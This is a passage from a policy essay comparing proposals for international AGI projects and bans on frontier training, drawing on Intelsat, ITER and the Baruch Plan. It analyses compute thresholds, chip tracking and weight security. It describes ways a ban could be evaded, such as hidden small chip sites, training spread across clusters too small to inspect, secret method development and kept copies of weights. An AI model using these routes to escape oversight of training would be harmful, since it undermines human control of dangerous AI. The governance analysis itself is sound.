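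On a few of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes if the committee hadn't decided within 60 days. These were the choice of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, when the decision concerned the first satellites or the goal of global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay the network but not stop it.

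Europe's protection could also have weakened as membership grew. If newcomers had taken their full 17 per cent and all voted with the United States, they would have met the 12.5-vote requirement without any European founder's vote. An unchanged supermajority rule written around the founding members can lose its purpose when new members join.

### From monopoly to private company

Intelsat's members were trying to build a single global system, and the interim agreements barred them from setting up regional ones. Much of the enforcement came from American control of launches. In 1965 a White House memorandum prohibited the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites in the United States, and Western Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The Soviet Union did not join, but most of its long-distance traffic was domestic and it had little reason to compete abroad. Its rival network,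 Intersputnik, dates from 1971 and remained small.

Comsat ran the system under the committee's supervision and hired other companies to build the satellites. It had to give contracts to members' companies in rough proportion to the members' quotas, but only where their bids matched the others on price, quality and delivery. Members could use inventions from the joint work royalty-free within the system. The agreement excluded inventions relating to launchers, so the United States did not share its rocket technology.

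Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, launched in April 1965. It was ready so soon partly because Comsat had ordered it before the interim agreements existed. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing but about two years after the treaty's target of late 1967. Forethought counts this as a success, and it is one by the standards of international projects.

The Europeans accepted American dominance partly because the interim agreements included a promise to negotiate permanent ones. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans hoped for better terms later and the Americans tried to make the interim period last. The treaty called for permanent arrangements by January 1970. The talks opened in February 1969, stalled over competing proposals, and began making progress again in 1970 after Japan and Australia suggested a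 compromise. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973.

Intelsat's permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent, regardless of the American share of traffic, and ended the American company Comsat's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. Each country had one vote in the assembly, while some other bodies used weighted votes. Members could now set up separate systems if they followed a set procedure.

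Nobody could have forced these terms on the United States. The interim agreements would have stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. According to the UN Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), the new terms needed approval from two-thirds of the member states, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas. With more than half the quotas, the United States could have blocked them indefinitely. It still agreed, which is the best evidence in any of these cases that a leading country will give up some control of a joint project. By then, though, it had already chosen the type of satellite it wanted and reached the developing countries.

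Competition helped lead Intelsat's members to privatise it in 2001. Domestic satellite systems appeared in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988. Intelsat had to lower its prices in rich countries, and because its rules required it to charge all customers the same prices, it had to lower them in poor countries too. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to support an organisation that won it friends in the developing world.

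### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in the south of France meant to produce energy from fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. ITER's *Governance week* (2026) lists the seven members as China, Euratom (for the European Union), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. A Council of all seven oversees the project and usually meets in June and November to review its schedule, budget and technical problems. The members have no exclusive right to fusion research, and private companies are pursuing it using other approaches.

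ITER's members contribute in kind, by building parts and shipping them to France. South Korea made four of the nine sectors of the steel vessel and Europe made the other five, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. The last sector weighs 440 tonnes and took 16 years to make. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported its arrival on 5 October 2026. Contributing in kind lets a government spend its money at home and gives its companies experience, but one late or faulty part can delay the whole project.

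ITER has had several faulty parts. *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that after leak tests in late 2021, engineers found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which protects the magnets from heat. Managers decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe, and workers had to lift out an installed section of the reactor. Slides by ITER's Alain Becoulet list five vessel sectors that needed repairs, four of them already on site.

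ITER was originally meant to produce energy by 2020, but the date is now 2039 and the cost has passed 25 billion dollars, according to The Daily Climate's *Delays and cost overruns challenge nuclear fusion project*. Sözcü reports that the latest delay will add about 5 billion euros and that experiments will start in 2034, about 18 years later than originally planned. Part of the latest delay, from 2025 to 2034, comes from a change of aim. Becoulet explains that managers designed the previous schedule to reach a first, symbolic experiment as fast as possible, whereas the new one starts with a phase of proper research, including some fusion, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*.

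The project has run better since then. In November 2025, ITER (2025) reported that it was slightly ahead of schedule and under its planned spending, and in July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine large modules almost half a year early. These comparisons are with the 2024 plan, which had moved the start back by nine years.

It is unclear how much of ITER's delay comes from having seven members. The Daily Climate also mentions the pandemic and design changes, and a machine that nobody has built before would probably have run late under one government. The members have at least kept working together. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions. This supports Sastry and colleagues, who cite ITER as an example of rivals working together, but its members have not had to trust each other with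 anything like the power AGI might give.

### Monopolies, deadlines and the leader's grip

Intelsat kept its monopoly because the United States, which wanted the monopoly, also controlled the rockets a rival would have needed to launch its satellites. The nearest equivalent for AGI is advanced chips, which the United States doesn't control alone. Forethought points out that Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML provide parts of the supply chain that nobody can currently replace. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could bargain for a better deal than Europe got in 1964, though a more equal negotiation might take longer. Chips are also harder to control than rockets, because a launch happens once, in public view, whereas the owner of a chip can use it for years.

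American officials promoting the Baruch Plan could threaten the Soviet Union or offer it a share in the proposed international atomic authority, but they couldn't stop it from building a bomb. A joint AGI project led by the United States would face a similar problem with China, unless chip controls were much more effective than any means of control available in 1946.

Intelsat is the only one of the three with an encouraging timeline, and even its permanent agreement took eight and a half years from the signing of the interim one. If Hassabis is right that AGI could arrive within four years, negotiators working at Intelsat's pace could sign interim terms in time but not permanent ones, so AGI would arrive while the leading country still had its temporary majority.

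The Europeans could accept a bad interim deal on Intelsat because their bargaining position was improving with time. US allies might not have that advantage in an AGI project, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the model. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control if its dominance is growing. An intelligence explosion would make that dominance grow very quickly, leaving the allies much weaker in the permanent negotiations than they were at the start. The problem is less serious for anyone who expects AI progress to be slow or the technology to spread easily.

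### How AGI differs from satellites, fusion and bombs

Satellite communication had military uses, but armed forces set up their own systems and left Intelsat to serve civilians. An AGI project could not separate military and civilian uses so easily. Even for satellites, American export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information from the military programmes. Forethought estimates that the AI market is already worth over 600 billion dollars, against about 23 billion for satellite communications. It argues that allies might accept a small share of something so valuable on terms that favour the United States. But that value also gives the leading country more reason to keep control.

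ITER is a poor guide to how governments in an AGI project would behave under pressure. If a private company achieves fusion power first, ITER's members will have wasted some money, but they won't be in danger. Members of an AGI project that fell 18 years behind would have strong reasons to leave it and build their own systems.

Of the three models, the Baruch Plan had stakes closest to those of AGI. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why AI could be harder to control than atomic weapons. Governments ran the early atomic programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb could do, while the accident risks of AI are harder to picture. A nuclear test is easier to detect than a training run. A country with enough warheads to strike back after an attack also gains little from having more, but nobody has identified a comparable point at which more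 capable AI stops being useful. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

The economic value of atomic energy was unclear in 1946, so most countries would have given up little by handing the dangerous work to the UN. But businesses around the world already depend on AI, and an AGI monopoly would require companies to stop developing their most valuable product.

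## Banning frontier training outside the project

An international project alone would give AI companies little reason to stop training their best models. The most complete proposals therefore ban frontier training outside the project, a rule called exclusivity. Inspectors would have to apply the ban before a model exists, when nobody can test what it does, so the proposals limit the computation used in training. This limit, called a compute threshold, is the maximum number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps such as multiplications, that a training run may use.

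Sastry and colleagues explain why governments can control computation more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, but chips are physical objects that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can count the operations the chips perform, and a government can prevent someone from getting them.

### MAGIC's two thresholds

Hausenloy and colleagues propose two limits on training compute for countries that join MAGIC. Developers could exceed the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, but their own governments would monitor those training runs closely, require reports and carry out regular audits. Training above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, would be illegal by default, and only MAGIC could do it. They suggest setting the Horizon Threshold at 10^24 FLOP, which they thought appropriate for the frontier models of 2023.

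If a start-up in a member country wanted to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, it would probably rent the chips from a cloud provider, and the law would require the provider to refuse the job. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring within a country, because providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. Other member countries would check that the start-up's government was enforcing the law, perhaps by inspecting data centres.

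The start-up might then try to buy its own chips. In 2023 most companies could buy Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, and nobody kept track of where the chips went. MAGIC's members would set up a directory of these chips and watch the supply chain. Hausenloy and colleagues cite researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. They expect that number to grow as chips become cheaper and more powerful.

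If the start-up moved abroad instead, it might find no chips there, because members would stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that had not signed and to signatories that broke the rules.

Relying on cloud providers to enforce the ban is a weak point. Google runs both a cloud business and a frontier laboratory, so its data-centre staff would be policing their own colleagues. A start-up that rents its computing is easy to stop, but the companies closest to AGI have the most control over their own computing, so governments would need inspectors inside those companies from the beginning.

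*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first written for the British AI summit of 2023, gives MAGIC a larger role. It keeps the 10^24 FLOP limit and explicitly exempts MAGIC from the ban. It also sets a lower "danger threshold", above which a company would first have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would maintain an emergency system for halting training or withdrawing a model from use, and governments would practise using it, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

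In Miotti's version, MAGIC would set the limit for everyone else, revise it, and decide how much risk was acceptable below it. That is a lot of authority for the only developer exempt from the limit. MAGIC could lower the limit to keep its lead and call this a safety measure, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was one. Hausenloy and colleagues leave decisions about training runs between the two thresholds to national governments, which would spread that part of the authority more widely.

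### Permission from Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI sets the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Members could train a larger model only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that they weren't giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Countries outside the project would have to show that they had stayed below the same limit to keep their trade in AI products. MacAskill's summary of the plan is stricter than his treaty, because members would agree to ban all frontier training outside the project.

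The draft lists the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority. The list doesn't include permitting an outside run or changing the limit, which the treaty leaves to the organisation. It does include enforcing the organisation's agreements, and a partner could argue that this covers both decisions. If it doesn't, the United States could make them alone with its 52 per cent of the votes. It could let an American company train a very large model but refuse a Japanese one, or raise the limit to suit its own industry. Its partners would do well to add both decisions to the list.

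MacAskill expects a monopoly to give the project time to slow down and to help it ban some dangerous uses and protect the model's weights. He also sees drawbacks, including less innovation and a greater risk that someone abuses the concentrated power. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he proposes a narrower ban.

Under this version, the project would have a monopoly only on runs above the limit that also aim at a dangerous ability. The main such ability is automating AI research, including chip design, because MacAskill thinks most of the other dangers follow from the sudden acceleration it would cause. The ban would also cover AI that could produce other catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train very large models for forecasting, policy analysis or ethical reasoning, and governments could pay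 them to do so. MacAskill would like such models to arrive before the dangerous ones, so that officials could use them to keep up.

MacAskill describes two ways of writing the rule. The project could license each large run to companies that it trusted and that accepted oversight. Alternatively, there could be no licences, but it would be a crime to train a model above the limit that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Licensing restricts companies more, and he considers the criminal rule riskier. Either way, so few companies could afford a run of this size that the project could audit each model at intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the company. A company that cheated would risk prison or a ban on further training, while an honest one could still make large profits. He compares the offence to financial fraud, which is illegal although no law can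 list every form of it.

The difficulty is that the forbidden ability overlaps with programming, which companies very much want to sell. AI researchers spend much of their time writing and testing software, so a model that is excellent at programming is already useful for AI research. MacAskill doesn't say how good it would have to be to break the rule. He also worries that a customer could retrain a permitted model until it gained a forbidden ability. In Forethought's summary of the series, he says he is uncertain whether the idea is technically feasible.

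The narrower ban would also be harder to enforce. Under a simple FLOP limit, any training run above the limit is illegal whatever its purpose, just as any dangerous atomic plant outside Baruch's proposed monopoly would have been. MacAskill's rule lacks this advantage but would spread authority more widely, since several companies would still be training some of the largest models in the world.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

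In September 2025, the largest training run for which the research organisation Epoch AI had published an estimate took about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP and half the limit of 10^27 in MacAskill's treaty. MAGIC's limit would have stopped every leading developer, while MacAskill's would have stopped none of the runs Epoch had estimated. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so a new limit could not remove them from circulation.

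Both limits would have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose that a model able to help design a pathogen takes 10^27 FLOP to train when the treaty begins, and that the computation needed falls threefold each year. The same model would take about 3.3×10^26 FLOP after one year and 1.1×10^26 after two. If the limit were still 10^27, a company could then legally train the model with a ninth of the permitted computation. The project would have to cut the limit to 1.1×10^26 to keep the protection it had at the start. At that rate, the limit would fall to MAGIC's 10^24 after a little over six years.

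Threefold a year is the lowest of the published estimates that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports, and the highest is 60-fold. At 60-fold, the compute needed to train the model in the example would drop below MAGIC's figure after about 20 months and below 3×10^23 FLOP after two years. With estimates this far apart, a committee couldn't know whether it had years to revise the limit or only months.

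Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A limit reviewed once a year could be badly out of date before the next review.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the threshold over time, and MacAskill's treaty allows for changes as efficiency improves. Politics would probably push the other way, because each cut would outlaw work that companies had done legally the year before, while customers waited for larger models. The thresholds in the proposals have also risen. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, compares several treaty proposals, including *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan with Miotti as first author. That plan would ban training above 10^27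 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. In 2023, Miotti and his co-authors had asked for a ban at 10^24. Keeping up with efficiency gains at the slow rate would have meant lowering the limit about fivefold in the eighteen months between the two proposals, but the new limit was a thousand times higher.

Even a well-chosen limit on training would not cover every way of making models more capable. Developers can improve a model's answers after training by letting it use more computation on each problem. They might also learn to train one model across many groups of chips, each too small to be inspected. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic between them, though a skilled adversary might evade the providers' checks.

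If algorithms keep improving, the limit eventually falls so low that ordinary computers can exceed it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that a ban lasting many years must also cover research into better training methods, an unpopular step they call necessary but regrettable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator might evade such a rule by developing new methods in a small secret data centre, then using them for the full training run in a large, monitored one. Inspectors could catch this by checking the code and training data submitted for the large run for unfamiliar techniques.

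A joint project makes the research problem worse, because its scientists would be looking for better methods while everyone else had to stop, and each method that leaked would reduce the computation a lawbreaker needed. MAGIC's plan to vet findings before releasing them would help with publications, but would do less to prevent a scientist who left the project from sharing a method from memory.

### What chip monitoring can verify

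Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They think existing methods could work for the known chips. Inspectors would work inside each large data centre, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. They could rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power.

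New chips are also fairly easy to track at present, because their makers depend on TSMC and ASML and can buy the high-speed memory they need from only three companies. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check that it arrived at a registered data centre. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that secure remote checks through the chips themselves would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since the estimate was published in 2024. Until such checks are ready, inspectors would have to work in person.

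Hidden chips are the hardest part of enforcing a ban. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many more, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

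Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with the power of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooler found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 chips. They admit that this figure rests on a single analysis, by Joshua Clymer. His software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

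These sizes determine how long a secret project would need. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half speed would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table extends their figure to larger sites, on the generous assumption that the extra chips work together without further losses.

| H100 chips at a hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 1.1×10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
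|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 36 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.6 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 13 days | 4 months |

Someone could break MAGIC's limit in four months with 100 chips in a container, which satellites would not help to find. At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about 3 million dollars, which a criminal group could afford. Breaking MacAskill's limit in the same time would take 100,000 chips and about 3 billion dollars, and a site that large is difficult to hide. But if the limit had to fall to 1.1×10^26 FLOP after two years, 10,000 chips would be enough to break it.

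So the higher limit is much easier to enforce. It protects people only if models trained below it are harmless, and Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much computation produces dangerous abilities. They chose 10^24 because they thought setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. If they are right about the danger, a treaty would have to control very small groups of chips, and the secret sites that satellites miss would become the main problem.

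A government that refused to sign could train frontier models openly. One tenth of the chips that Epoch attributes to China, if they were about as fast as H100s and worked together, could reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months. Scher and colleagues note that China is building its own chip supply chain, so cutting off chip exports would probably slow it but not stop it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. MAGIC would avoid this problem if China agreed to help lead it. MacAskill proposes inviting China to join later, after the founding members have settled the terms. If China declined, the ban would cover the project's allies but not its most capable rival.

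The prospect of a ban could also increase the hidden stock of chips. Barnett warns that governments might buy extra chips in advance to hide some from inspectors, and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. An exempt project could arouse particular suspicion, since its host country would have the best excuse for owning many chips.

### The objection to an exempt builder

Even if every outsider obeyed the ban, the joint project would still be building AGI. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think this is a mistake while nobody, including international bodies, knows how to make a very capable system pursue human aims. A multinational board could make better decisions than a company about who should benefit from the system, but it would not make the system any easier to control.

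Barnett, who also works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, adds that a dangerous model would be a problem even if nobody used it. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the largest public models occupy about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Suppose MAGIC trained a model able to do AI research, decided it was unsafe and deleted it. The United States and China would both have had scientists in the building, and neither could prove that it hadn't kept a copy. Each might then start work in secret for fear that the other had kept one. Governments would have to monitor the small groups of chips that could run the model, and monitoring works least well for groups that small.

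Theft is a serious danger for an exclusive project, because someone who stole the finished weights wouldn't need the multibillion-dollar training run that the ban would prohibit. Very strong security would reduce the risk, but it would have to hold for as long as the weights existed, against the intelligence services of every country the project had shut out.

Without rivals, the joint project would be free to stop and examine a model. This is a real advantage, and the objection goes too far if it treats the project as no better than a company. But MacAskill's plan would use up part of that advantage. To stay clearly ahead, the project would do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and thinks being able to stop and start is worth it. Anyone who doubts that the project would stop should reject that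 trade-off.

### A ban without an exemption

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, would ban everyone, including the governments that signed it, from building superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and it treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build it. The United States and China would lead the coalition through a two-member council, which would act only when both agreed. Either country could also veto decisions by the technical body that ran the system from day to day.

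Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to give the technical body access to all of its code and training data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to a model from before the agreement, since otherwise developers could keep improving the old ones.

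The agreement's chip rules are much stricter than MAGIC's. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, and governments would update their lists every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor chip production, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. If a government kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work by other means.

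The draft would let the technical body approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected. But no institution would have a standing right to train beyond the limits set for everyone else. The two governments would share the power to forbid AI work, and neither would gain a superintelligent system from it, whereas MAGIC would have the technology and the power to forbid others from developing it.

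Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement, people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and governments could misuse the system for monitoring researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, and that because it leaves the chips in place, a country that quit could quickly start a large training run, giving the others little time to respond.

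It is also unclear how the ban would end. Its proponents suggest lifting it once researchers had spent years solving problems of control and broadly agreed that their methods worked. They could do some of this work on existing models. But the hardest problems may appear only in more capable systems, which nobody would be allowed to train, so the condition might be very difficult to meet. Scher and colleagues would accept a long wait, possibly decades. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is closer to 1 per cent than to 10 would probably find that too long.

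### Would MAGIC stop?

Hausenloy and colleagues answer the objection by saying that MAGIC would build more capable systems only when it could show that the previous ones were safe. It would start with models about as capable as those available in 2023, such as GPT-4, and try to redesign them so that people could understand them and set firm limits on what they did. If it succeeded, it would slowly move to more capable ones. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a scientific breakthrough. They admit that safer designs may be slower and less useful, and that there is little evidence yet for any of them. MAGIC could choose such a design without losing to competitors, as a company would, because it would have none.

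Miotti describes a similar test for companies working just below the ban. They would have to show that a system was safe before building it, rather than leaving a regulator to show that it was dangerous. He uses this test to criticise AI companies' safety policies, which he says let development continue until testers find a dangerous ability. He also writes that AI experts don't know how to provide evidence of safety. If MAGIC applied the same standard to itself, it could hardly advance beyond its starting point.

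A MAGIC that kept this promise would therefore look much like the MIRI ban for its first years, except that it would also have a laboratory. MIRI's list of possible conditions for ending its ban includes a cautious, globally monitored development project. The two proposals disagree mainly about the order of events. MAGIC's founders would create the project first and trust it to wait, while Scher and colleagues would not allow anyone to build until the control problem had been solved.

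MAGIC's order has some practical advantages. Governments might be more willing to sign a ban if it came with a share in something useful, and scientists could study dangerous systems in one secure place instead of from a distance. But the project would have to keep its promise to stop even under pressure from members that had paid for it and wanted results. Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC would stop unless it had proof, but in their account MAGIC also produces the proof, so its scientists would be judging evidence on which their own work depended. A treaty could partly address these problems by giving the decision to a separate body that built nothing and needed outside agreement before it let the project continue.

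## Who may join, and what members and outsiders receive

A ban on frontier training would bind countries that had no part in writing it, so whoever sets up a joint project must decide which governments can join and what to offer the others for complying. Hausenloy and colleagues would open MAGIC to every state, while MacAskill would start with nine founding countries and let others buy in. The Centre for Future Generations wants a European laboratory with a few non-European partners, and would leave everyone else free to compete with it. Others prefer a project under the United Nations, which has 193 member states.

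### MAGIC: a wide ban and a small laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion MAGIC with a first group of supporters, as long as they made an early and credible promise that every other country could join. They want membership open partly because the ban works better the more countries apply it. They also expect developing countries to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI, and think these countries can't restrain global technology companies on their own. Joining MAGIC would give these countries some influence over how the technology develops.

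However, joining would not by itself give a country access to the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that inclusion may conflict directly with security, so they propose broad participation in the ban but would limit who takes part in the most advanced research. A selection process would consider each scientist's expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, and would aim for as much international representation as possible.

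If Kenya joined MAGIC, its government would have to stop cloud providers in Kenya from running large training jobs, and in return it would receive whatever medical or scientific results MAGIC released. If no Kenyan researcher was selected to work there, nobody from Kenya would see how the project had decided that a system was safe. Hausenloy and colleagues think such countries would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety. They are probably right about countries with no frontier developers, which would give up little by signing. The United States and China would give up much more and would surely insist on having their own people inside, so an organisation open to every country could easily end up with a small inner circle.

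The champions would also have leverage over everyone else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers treaties that would restrict AI until a global development project existed. If the restrictions could end only once a particular state had joined the project, that state could keep them in force by staying out. MAGIC's ban wouldn't depend on such a condition, but a project that needed both superpowers would give each of them similar leverage over its terms.

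### Nine founders and a share sale

Intelsat for AGI starts with a closed list of founding countries. MacAskill chose the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. He added the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the semiconductor industry depends on them, which gives their governments hard power in any negotiation over AI.

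By that test Taiwan also belongs on the list, since nobody can currently replace its chipmaker TSMC, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. According to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with his footnotes, Taiwan could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, and might get equity at a discount in exchange for providing chip factories. He also leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States wouldn't accept it, but he would encourage it to join later.

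This bargain is doubtful because Taiwan would certainly lose a founder's rights, while China would gain only an invitation to buy a minority stake in a project with an American majority. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar also write, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), that they would be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over AGI, so China would have reason to doubt how welcome it was.

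Other governments, economic areas such as the European Union, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity between them. The project would sell it in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies would share in the profits but couldn't vote. A country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board of governors. If the project raised a trillion dollars, which is what MacAskill expects a single training run to cost by the end of the decade, a seat would cost more than 10 billion dollars. France could afford that, but most African governments couldn't. The members could also vote to reject a country that was willing to pay and follow the rules.

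### A European laboratory with two kinds of member

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a project with a different purpose, which is to give Europe advanced AI systems that people can trust and make it less dependent on foreign ones. The founders would be the states of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The last three have centres of AI research in London, Zurich and Toronto, and could contribute substantial money. The paper doesn't propose the United States as a founder, and mentions "renewed American isolationism" as a reason for Europe and Britain to work together.

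Later members could join at one of two levels. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and receive only lower-security work, such as basic research and products that run on the laboratory's own servers. The entry criteria might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could take part in particular programmes under strict security rules. A company from a full member country could lose access if it had worrying ties to a government the members didn't trust.

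An existing member would guide each applicant through the process, an idea borrowed from a digital trade agreement that Singapore belongs to. Admitting a country could then require a supermajority of both the full membership and the founders. The Centre also proposes letting members suspend a country's votes, restrict its access to technology or expel it, for example for passing on secrets. It points out that international institutions often lack such rules and mentions Russia's veto at the UN.

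Each member government would send one political representative to a Member Representative Board. This board would appoint the executive director, define the terms of membership and approve the most important decisions about scaling up and releasing models. Two boards of independent experts would advise it. The mission alignment board would audit the laboratory and publish part of its findings, and the other would advise on training and deployment. Four more directors would help the executive director run the laboratory day to day. Companies could advise on the laboratory's governance but not control it.

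The Centre estimates that the first three years would cost 30 to 35 billion euros, including about 25 billion for data centres. Most of the early money would come from the EU, national governments and private partners. At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to basic research on making AI reliable. The Centre recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that combines public and private money, because this would be faster. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, while CERN took five years.

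Outsiders would have less access to the laboratory's models as the models became more valuable and more dangerous. At first it would publish its models openly, so a start-up in Nairobi could use them as freely as one in Paris. Once openness became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified firms that helped pay for the research. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use those models remotely. But because the Centre doesn't propose a monopoly, an excluded country could build its own system or buy one from an American or Chinese company. It would therefore lose much less than if it were excluded from a project that nobody could lawfully compete with.

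Europe has since started a smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative, which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December 2026. The title of the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a historic step for research into "sovereign" AI. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of states would own a non-profit laboratory that would choose its own projects, and other states could join the consortium. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised 800 million euros over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over a billion euros and that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

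That is about a thirtieth of the Centre's budget. The seven governments are also considering offering 100 million hours of processor time a year, equal to roughly 11,400 chips running continuously. The Centre reported in early 2025 that companies like OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips. The laboratory plans to work on models of the physical world and on scientific tools, and its founders haven't yet said under what licences it will publish its models. The Centre's three founders from outside the European Economic Area are not among the seven. The laboratory is far too small to take over the final steps to AGI, so it is best understood as a first test of whether European states will pool their computing.

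### A project for the whole UN

The case for a UN project starts with how few countries take part in governing AI today. Artigas and Manyika (2024), who chaired the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, found that seven countries had joined every initiative in a sample of major international ones outside the UN, while 118, mainly in the Global South, had joined none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes this as a deficit of participation despite hundreds of published guides, principles and frameworks.

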